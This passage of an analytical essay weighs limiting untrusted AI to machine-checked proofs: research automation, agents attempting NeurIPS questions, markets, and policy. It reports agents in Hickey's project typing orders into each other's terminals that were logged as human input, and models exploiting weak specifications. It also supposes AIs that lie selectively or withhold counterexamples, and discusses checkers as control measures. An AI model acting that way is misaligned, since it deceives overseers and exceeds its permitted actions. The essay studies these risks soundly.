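Here *f* is the share of the original working time that certified outputs can take over, and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose a project takes ten months, six of them spent on certifiable work. If that work came to take no time, four months would remain, and the project would be 2.5 times faster. If nine of the ten months were certifiable instead, one month would remain, and the project would be 10 times faster.

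| Certifiable share of the work (*f*) | Speed-up if that share becomes 10 times faster | Speed-up if it becomes instant |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Once AI provers are reasonably fast, the value of certified outputs depends mostly on how much of the work people can specify. If 60 percent of the work can be certified, raising that share to 90 percent matters much more than replacing a fast prover with an instant one.

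Writing specifications also takes time. If it adds one month to the ten-month project, the speed-up falls from 2.5 to 2 at 60 percent, and from 10 to 5 at 90 percent. But instant proofs may also shorten the remaining work, as with the mathematician who can test a definition in a morning. The formula also assumes that people do the remaining work as well as before. If a team picks the wrong project, finishing it ten times faster only gives the team a chance to notice the mistake sooner.

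For drugs, the certifiable share of the time is probably small. If a ten-year programme consists of two years of design and analysis and eight years of laboratory work, trials and approvals, making the two years instant speeds up the whole by a factor of only 1.25. (The split is invented, but patients can't respond to a treatment any faster because someone has proved a theorem.)

The economists Jones and Tonetti find a similar pattern in a growth model fitted to the US economy. Automation makes growth accelerate, but very slowly, because the tasks that improve least, which they call "weak links", hold back the rest.

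### How much of research could carry a certificate?

Nobody has measured *f* for AI research. The closest evidence concerns how much of the work AI can automate. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) reports interviews with eight researchers, who described their work and judged tests of AI engineering ability. Six predicted that an AI able to pass the tests would automate a good deal of AI research, and some of their descriptions suggested about half of current working hours. Automating half the hours would speed up research by a factor of at most 2. One participant warned that the true effect could be much larger or smaller, and two doubted the tests because research depends on more open-ended tasks. Epoch AI also found that coming up with hypotheses and implementing them are both crucial, but that researchers spend most of their time on implementation.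 A bad hypothesis can waste all the hours that follow, so the small share of time spent on hypotheses understates their importance.

The share of work that can be certified must be smaller than the share that can be automated. Much of the code AI researchers write is meant to improve a model, and they find out whether it does by training the model and measuring the result. An AI can write the code, train the model and measure the result without proving anything.

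Job statistics don't help much either. O\*NET, the standard American database of occupations, describes computer research scientists with tasks such as analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* calls such tasks far too broad for tracking the automation of AI research. Epoch AI made its own list instead, which divides the work into six phases. Every phase has a part that an AI might certify and a part that it couldn't:

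| Phase | Could carry a certificate | Couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | The schedule fits the budget | Which problem to work on |
| Design | The components' stated requirements don't conflict | Whether the idea is promising |
| Build | The code meets its specification | Whether the training data suit the purpose |
| Run | The job stays within its memory limit | Whether an odd-looking run is worth continuing |
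| Analyse | Someone calculated the averages correctly | What the results mean |
| Communicate | The numbers in the report match the records | Whether the report stresses what matters |

OpenAI used these phases to classify what its researchers' AI agents do. In September it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. Agents were writing more code than in January and increasingly monitored experiments and gave technical help, but still very little of what they wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide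 whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

These are the company's own measurements, and the amount of text is a poor guide to importance. A one-sentence decision to abandon a project may save a year. OpenAI's figures on human help are more informative. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once. OpenAI also expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, consistent with Amdahl's law.

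Economists have begun to model how AI could speed up AI research, and METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) introduces one set of these models. But a model can't replace a measurement of the share of research hours spent on work that people could have specified. Until someone records those hours, 60 and 90 percent are both guesses, and 60 percent already looks high for AI research.

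### Two papers that the experts rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how well agents handle the judgement as well as the engineering. They gave agents the central questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing credit. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results like conference submissions.

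One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's parameters. The other was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing servers and ran hundreds of experiments. But the researchers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agent working on the detector considered six approaches, abandoned them all within 14 hours, and spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original question, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The other agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

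A checker could have certified much of this work. The agents supplied code to reproduce every result, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they had misrepresented their data to make a result look better. Proving every number correct would not have improved either paper, because the objections were to the agents' choice of experiments and the conclusions they drew from them.

The sample is tiny, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way when the team repeated the detector task with it, but neither model tested is the strongest available now. The team also doesn't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is this open-ended. The result is weak evidence about what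 models will do in 2028, though it is good evidence about these two models in mid-2026.

Better models wouldn't remove the objection, though. If next year's agent writes a paper that the experts accept, they will be relying on human judgement. The paper still won't have a certificate, so anyone following the proof-only restriction would have to discard it.

### Research that people can check without a proof

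Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they check whether a measured score has improved. In "normal science", which for him includes mathematics, they rely on experiments and formal methods. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue, and he considers humanity's record there fairly weak. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science here because people could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

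Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating alignment research that people can test by experiment, such as showing that a model behaves differently when its input suggests that nobody is watching. He would then use large amounts of that research to find better ways of evaluating conceptual alignment research. For instance, researchers could have two AI systems debate a question whose answer the researchers know, and test whether the debate leads a judge who doesn't know it to the right answer.

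The proof-only restriction would block this plan early. A machine-checked proof can't certify an experimental result, and Carlsmith thinks experiments are more central to this work than formal methods. So the restriction would exclude both the alignment research he is most hopeful about and the conceptual research he worries about.

People could relax the restriction and repeat the AI's experiments. That would protect them against invented results but not against a misleading choice of experiments. Carlsmith compares this to code review, where a process that reliably catches an employee's innocent mistakes may miss bugs the employee is trying to hide. People usually have other reasons to believe that a human colleague is trying to do good work, but they lack those reasons with an AI they don't trust, which is why they wanted proofs.

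A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that AI companies can ultimately measure their progress in capabilities by revenue, while people have only their own fallible judgement to assess alignment. If so, research that makes AI more powerful may be easier to automate than research that makes it safe.

### Breaking a judgement into checkable parts

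One reply is that a judgement often contains many smaller claims, some of which an AI can prove. Suppose officials want to know who attacked their power grid. An AI argues that the attackers signed their software with a particular secret key, that only one foreign agency holds this key, and that the agency was therefore responsible. A checker can confirm the signature and the logic. The officials then know that the conclusion depends on whether anyone else has the key, and they can send their own specialists to investigate.

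This is better than an unexplained accusation. But the AI chose which argument to present, and it may have left out evidence that the agency's key was stolen last year. The certificate wouldn't reveal that omission, because it shows only that the conclusion follows from the stated premises.

The method works well for a drug programme because so much of the programme consists of separate calculations, such as doses, manufacturing limits and statistics. It works poorly for a research agenda. People could check that the agenda's theorems hold and that its technique detects deception that researchers have planted in today's models. But the decision to fund the agenda depends mainly on whether success with planted deception predicts success with real deception, and people couldn't check that.

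Somebody also has to put the parts back together. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, an AI reviewer never accepted any of the agents' drafts and found many of the faults that the human experts later considered most damning. But it listed them among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important, mostly responding by adding caveats. Both agents also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the stricter AI reviewer can recognise a good paper or rejects everything.

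Carlsmith doubts that dividing an evaluation into small tasks can always replace expertise. He argues that a large team of people without physics training probably could not evaluate a new result in string theory this way.

### Advice that follows from a stated model

ARIA's programme aims for more than isolated facts. Ammann lists "R&D planning and roadmapping", epidemiology and the optimisation of clinical trials among possible applications. She describes "certified decision-support", such as a planning tool whose recommendations carry checkable guarantees relative to a formal model. She suggests that when the causes in a scientific model are uncertain, it may be necessary to verify the model's consistency instead of its correctness.

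In a small model of a funding decision, a funder can support one of two research agendas. The first has a 10 percent chance of success and would remove 20 percent of the risk from advanced AI, so on average it removes 2 percent. The second has a 2 percent chance of success and would remove 80 percent of the risk, for an average of 1.6 percent. An AI can prove that the first is the better choice in this model.

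If the second agenda's chance of success is 3 percent, however, it removes 2.4 percent on average and becomes the better choice. Nobody can tell a 2 percent chance from a 3 percent chance in a field this young, so the proof that the first agenda is better is nearly useless as advice. A more useful theorem about the same model is that the second agenda is better whenever its chance of success exceeds 2.5 percent. The funder then knows which number to debate, and the theorem holds whatever that number turns out to be.

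In a crisis, formal models suit logistics. If officials know how much fuel each hospital has and which roads are open, an AI can supply a delivery plan with a proof that no hospital will run out within three days under those conditions. It can't supply a similar proof that retaliation will deter an attacker, because nobody has an adequate model of the attacker's leaders.

Designing a drug trial is close to an ideal use of machine-checked proofs. Suppose 30 percent of patients recover without a drug, and researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting that the drug raises this to 40 percent. With the usual 5 percent limit on false alarms, they need about 350 patients in each group. An AI can prove such calculations correct for much more complicated trials, including ones that change as results come in. Better designs could save money and spare some patients a useless treatment. But each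 proof has to assume how much the drug helps, which is what the trial is supposed to find out.

Formal models can also help with disputed standards, up to a point. ARIA's programme is interested in ways for people to deliberate about acceptable risks, and in mathematical bargaining methods that combine their preferences. A checker could confirm that a plan follows from people's stated preferences and the agreed bargaining rule, but this would give people who reject the rule no reason to accept the plan.

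Ammann acknowledges that as AI takes over the proofs, what people have to trust is increasingly the specifications and assumptions. When the output is advice, those assumptions contain most of what people wanted the adviser to tell them.

### Keeping score

People can also judge an AI adviser by its record. An AI can't prove that a drug has a 70 percent chance of passing its next trial, but people can collect many such forecasts and check whether about 70 percent of those drugs pass. Carlsmith suggests testing AI forecasters on events that happened after their training data ends, so nobody has to wait for the outcomes.

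Building a track record takes many comparable questions. Suppose officials want to distinguish an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time from one who is right 60 percent of the time. If they accept a 1 in 20 chance of approving the worse adviser and a 1 in 5 chance of rejecting the better one, they need about 140 independent yes-or-no questions. Companies start enough drug trials to supply that many, but governments don't face 140 comparable crises, and hardly any alignment agendas have run long enough to show whether they succeeded.

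Advice is also hard to check because it compares several actions and people take only one. If an AI predicts that cutting foreign network links will stop an attack and that leaving them open will make it worse, officials who cut the links will never learn whether the second prediction was right. Drug researchers can compare outcomes by giving some patients the drug and others a placebo, but a government cannot try both responses to the same crisis.

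An untrusted AI could also forecast honestly for years and then lie on the one question that matters to it. Good scores are evidence of ability, and of honesty in situations like those already tested. People could certify some of the bookkeeping, such as that the AI committed to its forecasts before the events and that the scores were calculated correctly. The forecast itself would still be uncertified, so using it means giving up the strict form of the proof-only restriction.

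### Leaving the judgement to people

The simplest reply is to keep the restriction and have people make the judgements, as they do now, while AI does everything it can certify. OpenAI's researchers already divide the work roughly this way, though they don't require proofs. Hickey reserved his own attention for statements, designs and rulings.

Limiting AI outputs to machine-checked proofs would change little about who makes the decisions in drug programmes, and companies would get better calculations and designs. In a crisis, officials would get certified supply plans and hardened computers, but they would still decide whether to retaliate. They might be slower than an opponent who lets an AI decide, but most people would probably accept that disadvantage for decisions that could start a war.

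Alignment research is harder to assess. Both experts in the Kirgis experiment found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents went wrong later, when those hypotheses failed and they needed to start again. A researcher who checked in once a day might have noticed this and told them to start again. The experiment didn't test daily check-ins, which could make an agent much more productive than it is alone. But they wouldn't improve the choice of research agenda, and if people have been pursuing the wrong agendas, certified tools would speed up work on those agendas.

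A developer could also accept only certified outputs from its most capable and least trusted model, while taking ordinary advice from a weaker one that it has better grounds to trust. The advice would be limited by the weaker model's ability, which may be enough to help a team plan its week but not to see what the whole field has missed.

Leaving judgement to people also assumes that they can supply it. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith expects AI systems to face philosophical questions that people can't answer for them. That problem is less pressing for an AI that only proves theorems than for one that acts in the world, which is a point in favour of the restriction.

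### Who decides what to prove?

Even under a strict proof-only restriction, somebody has to choose which theorems to prove. People can do this without AI for much security software, but Bob's complaint about the shortage of theorems at MIRI still applies to alignment theory.

Even for software, people may not be able to read specifications fast enough to keep up with AI. If each one takes ten minutes, which is only a guess, one person would need about 56 working days to read the 2,705 specifications in the Vero benchmark, whereas agents can work on all the repositories at once. Anyone who wants large amounts of certified software will therefore be tempted to let AI write the specifications and choose which ones a person should read. The AI's judgement would then influence the results even though every output had passed the checker.

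Hickey tries to limit this by treating his own answers to the agents' questions as the truth about what he wants. He does not let agents weaken a statement to make it easier to prove, and he fixes the criteria for success before the work begins because, as he puts it, a specification written after the code is only a description. The agents' questions still affect what he thinks about, so their judgement plays some part.

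An AI can also criticise a specification in a way that people can partly check. If the sorting specification requires only an ordered result, the AI could submit a program that always returns an empty list. People would see the gap and could fix it without trusting the AI's opinion.

If the AI submits no such program, people learn much less, because it may be withholding one. Even this kind of criticism is some way off for an alignment agenda, because people first need to state the agenda formally and precisely enough for an AI to attack it.

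## Would developers who accept only proved outputs keep up with those who do not?

A developer that follows the proof-only restriction can't sell most of the advice, research and conversation that a powerful model could produce, while its competitors can. If customers leave for those competitors, the most widely used AI systems will lack the restriction, which will then protect very few people.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but denies that this can replace work on the safety of general AI. His first reason is that explicit software won't match machine learning at the things machine learning does best. He would happily use explicit software where it does better, but he expects people to keep using unproved systems elsewhere, so somebody will still have to deal with the risks from those systems.

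In speech recognition, for example, engineers spent decades writing rules before learned systems overtook them, and nobody can formally specify "this recording contains the word *ship*". The proof-only restriction allows a neural network to write the explicit program, so the program needn't be one that people could have written. But the program still has to do the job as well as the network would, and it needs a specification of the job.

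### Where proofs save money

Hickey claims that proofs make AI more productive, because people can't read agents' output fast enough. In the last five days of his project, his agents added 56,951 lines of Lean. Reading them at 200 lines an hour, which is a guess, would have taken 285 hours, but Hickey worked for about 37. The Riemann proof is a more extreme case. Alpöge says no human could check it by reading, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, so it would be nearly worthless without a checker.

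For software, though, the alternative to a proof is usually a test. The agents that translated Bun relied on a compiler and a test suite, with no proofs of the program's behaviour. Hickey didn't run his agents without proofs for comparison. In one of the three runs behind the cost ratio he withdrew, verification overhead was within the 10-to-100-times range he had claimed to avoid.

Human review costs 50 cents per line if an engineer costs $100 an hour and reviews 200 lines an hour. The four earlier estimates for proving a line of code with AI range from $0.15 to $180, and only the lowest is below 50 cents. A proof can be worth more than a review because it rules out errors that a reviewer would miss, but many customers would not otherwise have paid for either.

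AI is clearly cheaper than human specialists when the customer needs a proof anyway. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for under $500. A similar job had taken three specialists five months, which at $10,000 per specialist per month would cost $150,000, more than 300 times as much. Both figures are for producing a proof, so they don't show that a company selling proved software can undercut one that sells unproved software.

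Cloud companies are among those that benefit most from proofs because one verified component protects many users. Amazon can spread the cost of its verified isolation engine over everyone who rents the machines. In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Ammann similarly argues that engineers can reuse a world model and its specifications, whereas developers have to repeat many safety tests for every new AI model. She also says that many businesses can't use AI productively because they have to double-check everything it produces.

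Proofs can slow a company down. According to Inc. Russia, Apple has verified a cryptographic library, and its specialists have to be cautious about updates because audits take so long. Encryption changes rarely, so the delay is tolerable there, but it would seriously handicap a company that ships new features every week.

### What customers buy now

Investors expect a market for verified software. Axiom, a start-up with about 20 employees, raised $200 million at a $1.6 billion valuation, according to The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026). CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* reports that Axiom's rival Harmonic, valued at $1.45 billion, now offers to verify C programs and Verilog chip designs. Inc. Russia reports that Harmonic has raised $295 million in total and that a third start-up,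 &Truth, has raised $70 million.

These three sums total $565 million, and they are investments rather than sales. Unrestricted AI is far ahead in revenue. OpenAI alone earns tens of billions of dollars a year, mostly from chatbots and agents whose answers come without proofs.

No good measurement exists of how much present AI use could carry a certificate, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose programming makes up 40 percent of what customers pay for, and they could supply an adequate specification for a quarter of it. Suppose also that agents complete 63 percent of those jobs, as GPT-5.5 did with the repositories in the Vero benchmark. Then about 6 percent of present use (0.4 × 0.25 × 0.63) could carry a certificate. A company that sold only certified outputs would have to charge about 16 times as much per job to earn as much as its unrestricted rivals.

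The first two numbers are invented. If customers could specify all their programming, the share would rise to 25 percent and the necessary price would fall to four times the usual one. Better specifications would therefore help a restricted company a good deal but still leave it at a large disadvantage.

The restriction would also slow the company's own research. OpenAI's researchers already rely heavily on agents, mostly for work that nobody proves correct. A company that did without this help would probably build its next model later than its rivals.

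If a developer that accepts only proved outputs were losing customers, it could drop the restriction and start selling the unrestricted product they wanted the next day. It would already have that product, because the checker is separate from the model.

### Putting a tool in a loop

Hatfield-Dodds's second argument is that people will turn tools into agents. Once a company releases a tool, somebody will ask it which action would be best and have it write the answer as commands for a robot. A short program can then carry out the commands, report what happened and ask again. He says this "trivial for-loop" is the only difference between a tool and an agent.

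The proof-only restriction blocks the simplest version, because "the best action" isn't a theorem. But a customer with a formal model of the robot can ask for something more precise. Suppose a program controls a heated tank, and the specification says that no command may raise the temperature by more than 5 degrees. If the program requests 20 commands in a row, the tank can get 100 degrees hotter even though every command passed the checker. A limit on the temperature itself would prevent this, as the safe set did for the power line. But the customer writes the specification, and may not think to include such a limit or may not care.

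Hickey's agents already worked in a loop with a proof checker. They added 12,310 lines of Lean in almost 21 hours, their longest stretch without instructions from him. But one agent also typed instructions into the others' terminals, and the logs recorded these as human input. Hickey found almost 12 hours of such traffic in the final five days, including orders that he disowned. Every theorem in the record was still correct, but the proofs did not limit what the agents did with his computers.

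A developer can avoid this by giving the model no terminal and no channel except the checker. Customers could then build agents only from certified parts, which would limit them to tasks that someone has formally modelled. So the argument is weaker against a strict proof-only restriction than against tools in general. The argument is very strong once people have the model itself, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the checker.

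### Three policies

People who favour certified outputs may have any of three policies in mind:

| Policy | What it needs | Adoption by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers use nothing from AI except certified outputs | Laws in every country with leading developers, and a way to check compliance | No government or major developer is known to have adopted it |
| Critical sectors use only certified outputs | Procurement rules, standards, liability or insurance that reward proofs | Pilot projects and draft standards, but no general requirement |
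| Everyone may use certified outputs alongside ordinary AI | Customers who will pay for them | Already under way, for example at Amazon |

The total restriction would need something like the agreements between rivals discussed earlier, because a law in one country would mostly send customers abroad. A start-up called Midas sells the nearest commercial equivalent, a barrier that is supposed to let through only proved results. According to BetaNews' *Midas wants AI systems to prove that confident-sounding responses are actually right*, the company has raised $10 million. Its founders' claims are much broader than what researchers have shown to be possible, and a customer who buys the barrier can still use ordinary AI for everything else.

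A rule for critical sectors is more realistic, because water companies and chatbot developers don't compete with each other. But in 2026 the US government dropped even a much weaker requirement, that its software suppliers sign a form attesting that they followed secure development practices. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) reports that the White House budget office (OMB) withdrew this requirement in January. Under OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), each agency may choose whether to use the form. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Last Mile Cybersecurity* (2026) finds that the government also sets few cybersecurity requirements for the infrastructure it funds through grants.

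The US military is more interested. A Senate committee told the Pentagon to plan how to bring DARPA's formal methods into ordinary production, and Shull (2026), in *Provable Security*, outlined a strategy that was still awaiting a decision. It has five levels of evidence that a contract could require:

1. A description of the system's architecture, extracted automatically.
2. A description of every valid input at every interface.
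3. A certificate of memory safety.
4. Proofs of stated properties.
5. Proofs that the system works correctly and resists specified threats.

This suits procurement because an official can ask for a certificate without understanding the proof, and a programme can start at a low level and move up. Shull says that over 20 military programmes have taken up DARPA's technology and that a 2025 assessment found benefits for cost, quality and schedule. He gives no figures for those benefits, and pilot projects meant to supply better data run until 2028. He attributes slow progress partly to a lack of guidance that would reward adoption.

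Europe's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products and will apply in full from December 2027. Companies that follow an official harmonised standard count as complying with the requirements it covers. June Andronick, who heads the seL4 Foundation and a company that sells verification, told the seL4 Summit (2026) that the draft standard for operating systems hadn't mentioned formal verification. Under that draft, a supplier with a proved system would also have had to produce weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors. The drafters have since accepted her three additions, which let suppliers use proofs to show that a system works correctly, protects data from alteration and keeps it confidential.

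Public consultation on the draft, ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for operating systems* (2026), closed in October. As of 11 November, no standard under the act was in force as a harmonised standard, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. Sorena's *harmonised standards and common specifications* explains that using one will be voluntary. The additions would therefore remove a penalty on proofs without requiring anyone to produce them.

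Making developers liable for bugs could do more to encourage proofs. Kleppmann points out that users bear much of the cost of bugs, so developers have too little reason to prevent them. Suppose a program's flaws cost its users $1 million a year, and a proof that would prevent half of that costs $200,000 a year to maintain. Society would gain $300,000 a year from the proof. But a developer who pays only a tenth of the damage would lose $150,000 a year by maintaining it, because the proof would save the developer only $50,000. The developer would break even if it had to pay 40 percent of the damage.

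An insurer could have the same effect by charging less for proved systems, but it would need data on how much those systems reduce losses, and little exists. A law could also protect companies from liability if they meet a formal standard. That would be dangerous if the standard left something out, because companies would have less reason to look for the omission.

The third policy, using certified outputs alongside ordinary AI, needs no new law. According to Inc. Russia, chipmakers including Nvidia are testing Harmonic's tools. More companies will probably follow as proofs get cheaper. But under this policy people also use the untrusted model's unproved advice, code and plans. They get safer software but not protection from the model itself, which the proof-only restriction was originally meant to provide.

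### Better provers may speed up AI

All three policies create demand for AI that is better at proofs, which could speed up AI progress in general. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Determining which attempts succeeded is slow and unreliable for essays or plans. Tan calls proof checkers ideal for this step, because they check every attempt automatically and always give the same result for the same attempt. DeepSeek-Prover, a Chinese model, learned to write proofs this way, with Lean checking its attempts.

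ARIA expects AI companies to train their models with its tools. Dalrymple said in 2025 that the companies were eager for hard new training tasks, and that ARIA would release its toolkit openly so that they could use it. He expects a proof checker to be harder to game than a set of tests. He also considers the arrangement a "win-win", because models trained with the tools will be better at using them. But the models can still exploit a weak specification, as Tan's did.

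It is less clear how far the skill carries over to other work. Axiom says that its system, which learned from mathematical proofs, also scored highly on a test of verifying code. That is encouraging for verification, but both tasks consist of writing formal proofs. Results in ordinary language are mixed. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) describes training a model on logic problems by having it write a full Lean proof after each piece of reasoning. Only 13.8 percent of attempts earned the reward on one set of problems and 4.4 percent on another. The resulting model was less accurate and reasoned less soundly than when training rewarded only correct final answers.

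The low success rates help explain why. The training method compares several attempts at the same problem, so a problem provides no training signal if every attempt fails. Assuming eight attempts, each with a 4.4 percent chance of success, all eight fail about 70 percent of the time, though real problems differ in difficulty. The signal should improve as models get better at Lean, so this is weak evidence about the strongest models. Researchers are still pursuing the idea, for example in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026).

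The usual reply is that companies are developing these skills anyway. Dalrymple assumed this when he changed ARIA's plans, and a year later Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Metz's *Cyber Defence* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that hope to verify the world's software with Lean. These companies have strong commercial reasons to train better provers without public money.

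That reply is probably right about the direction, but it weakens the case for funding provers as much as the case against it. If good provers will exist in two years whatever ARIA does, ARIA's tools do little harm or good by speeding up their development. Public money would then achieve more if spent on work that AI companies have less reason to do, such as writing specifications for old software, and on getting water companies and hospitals to install the results.
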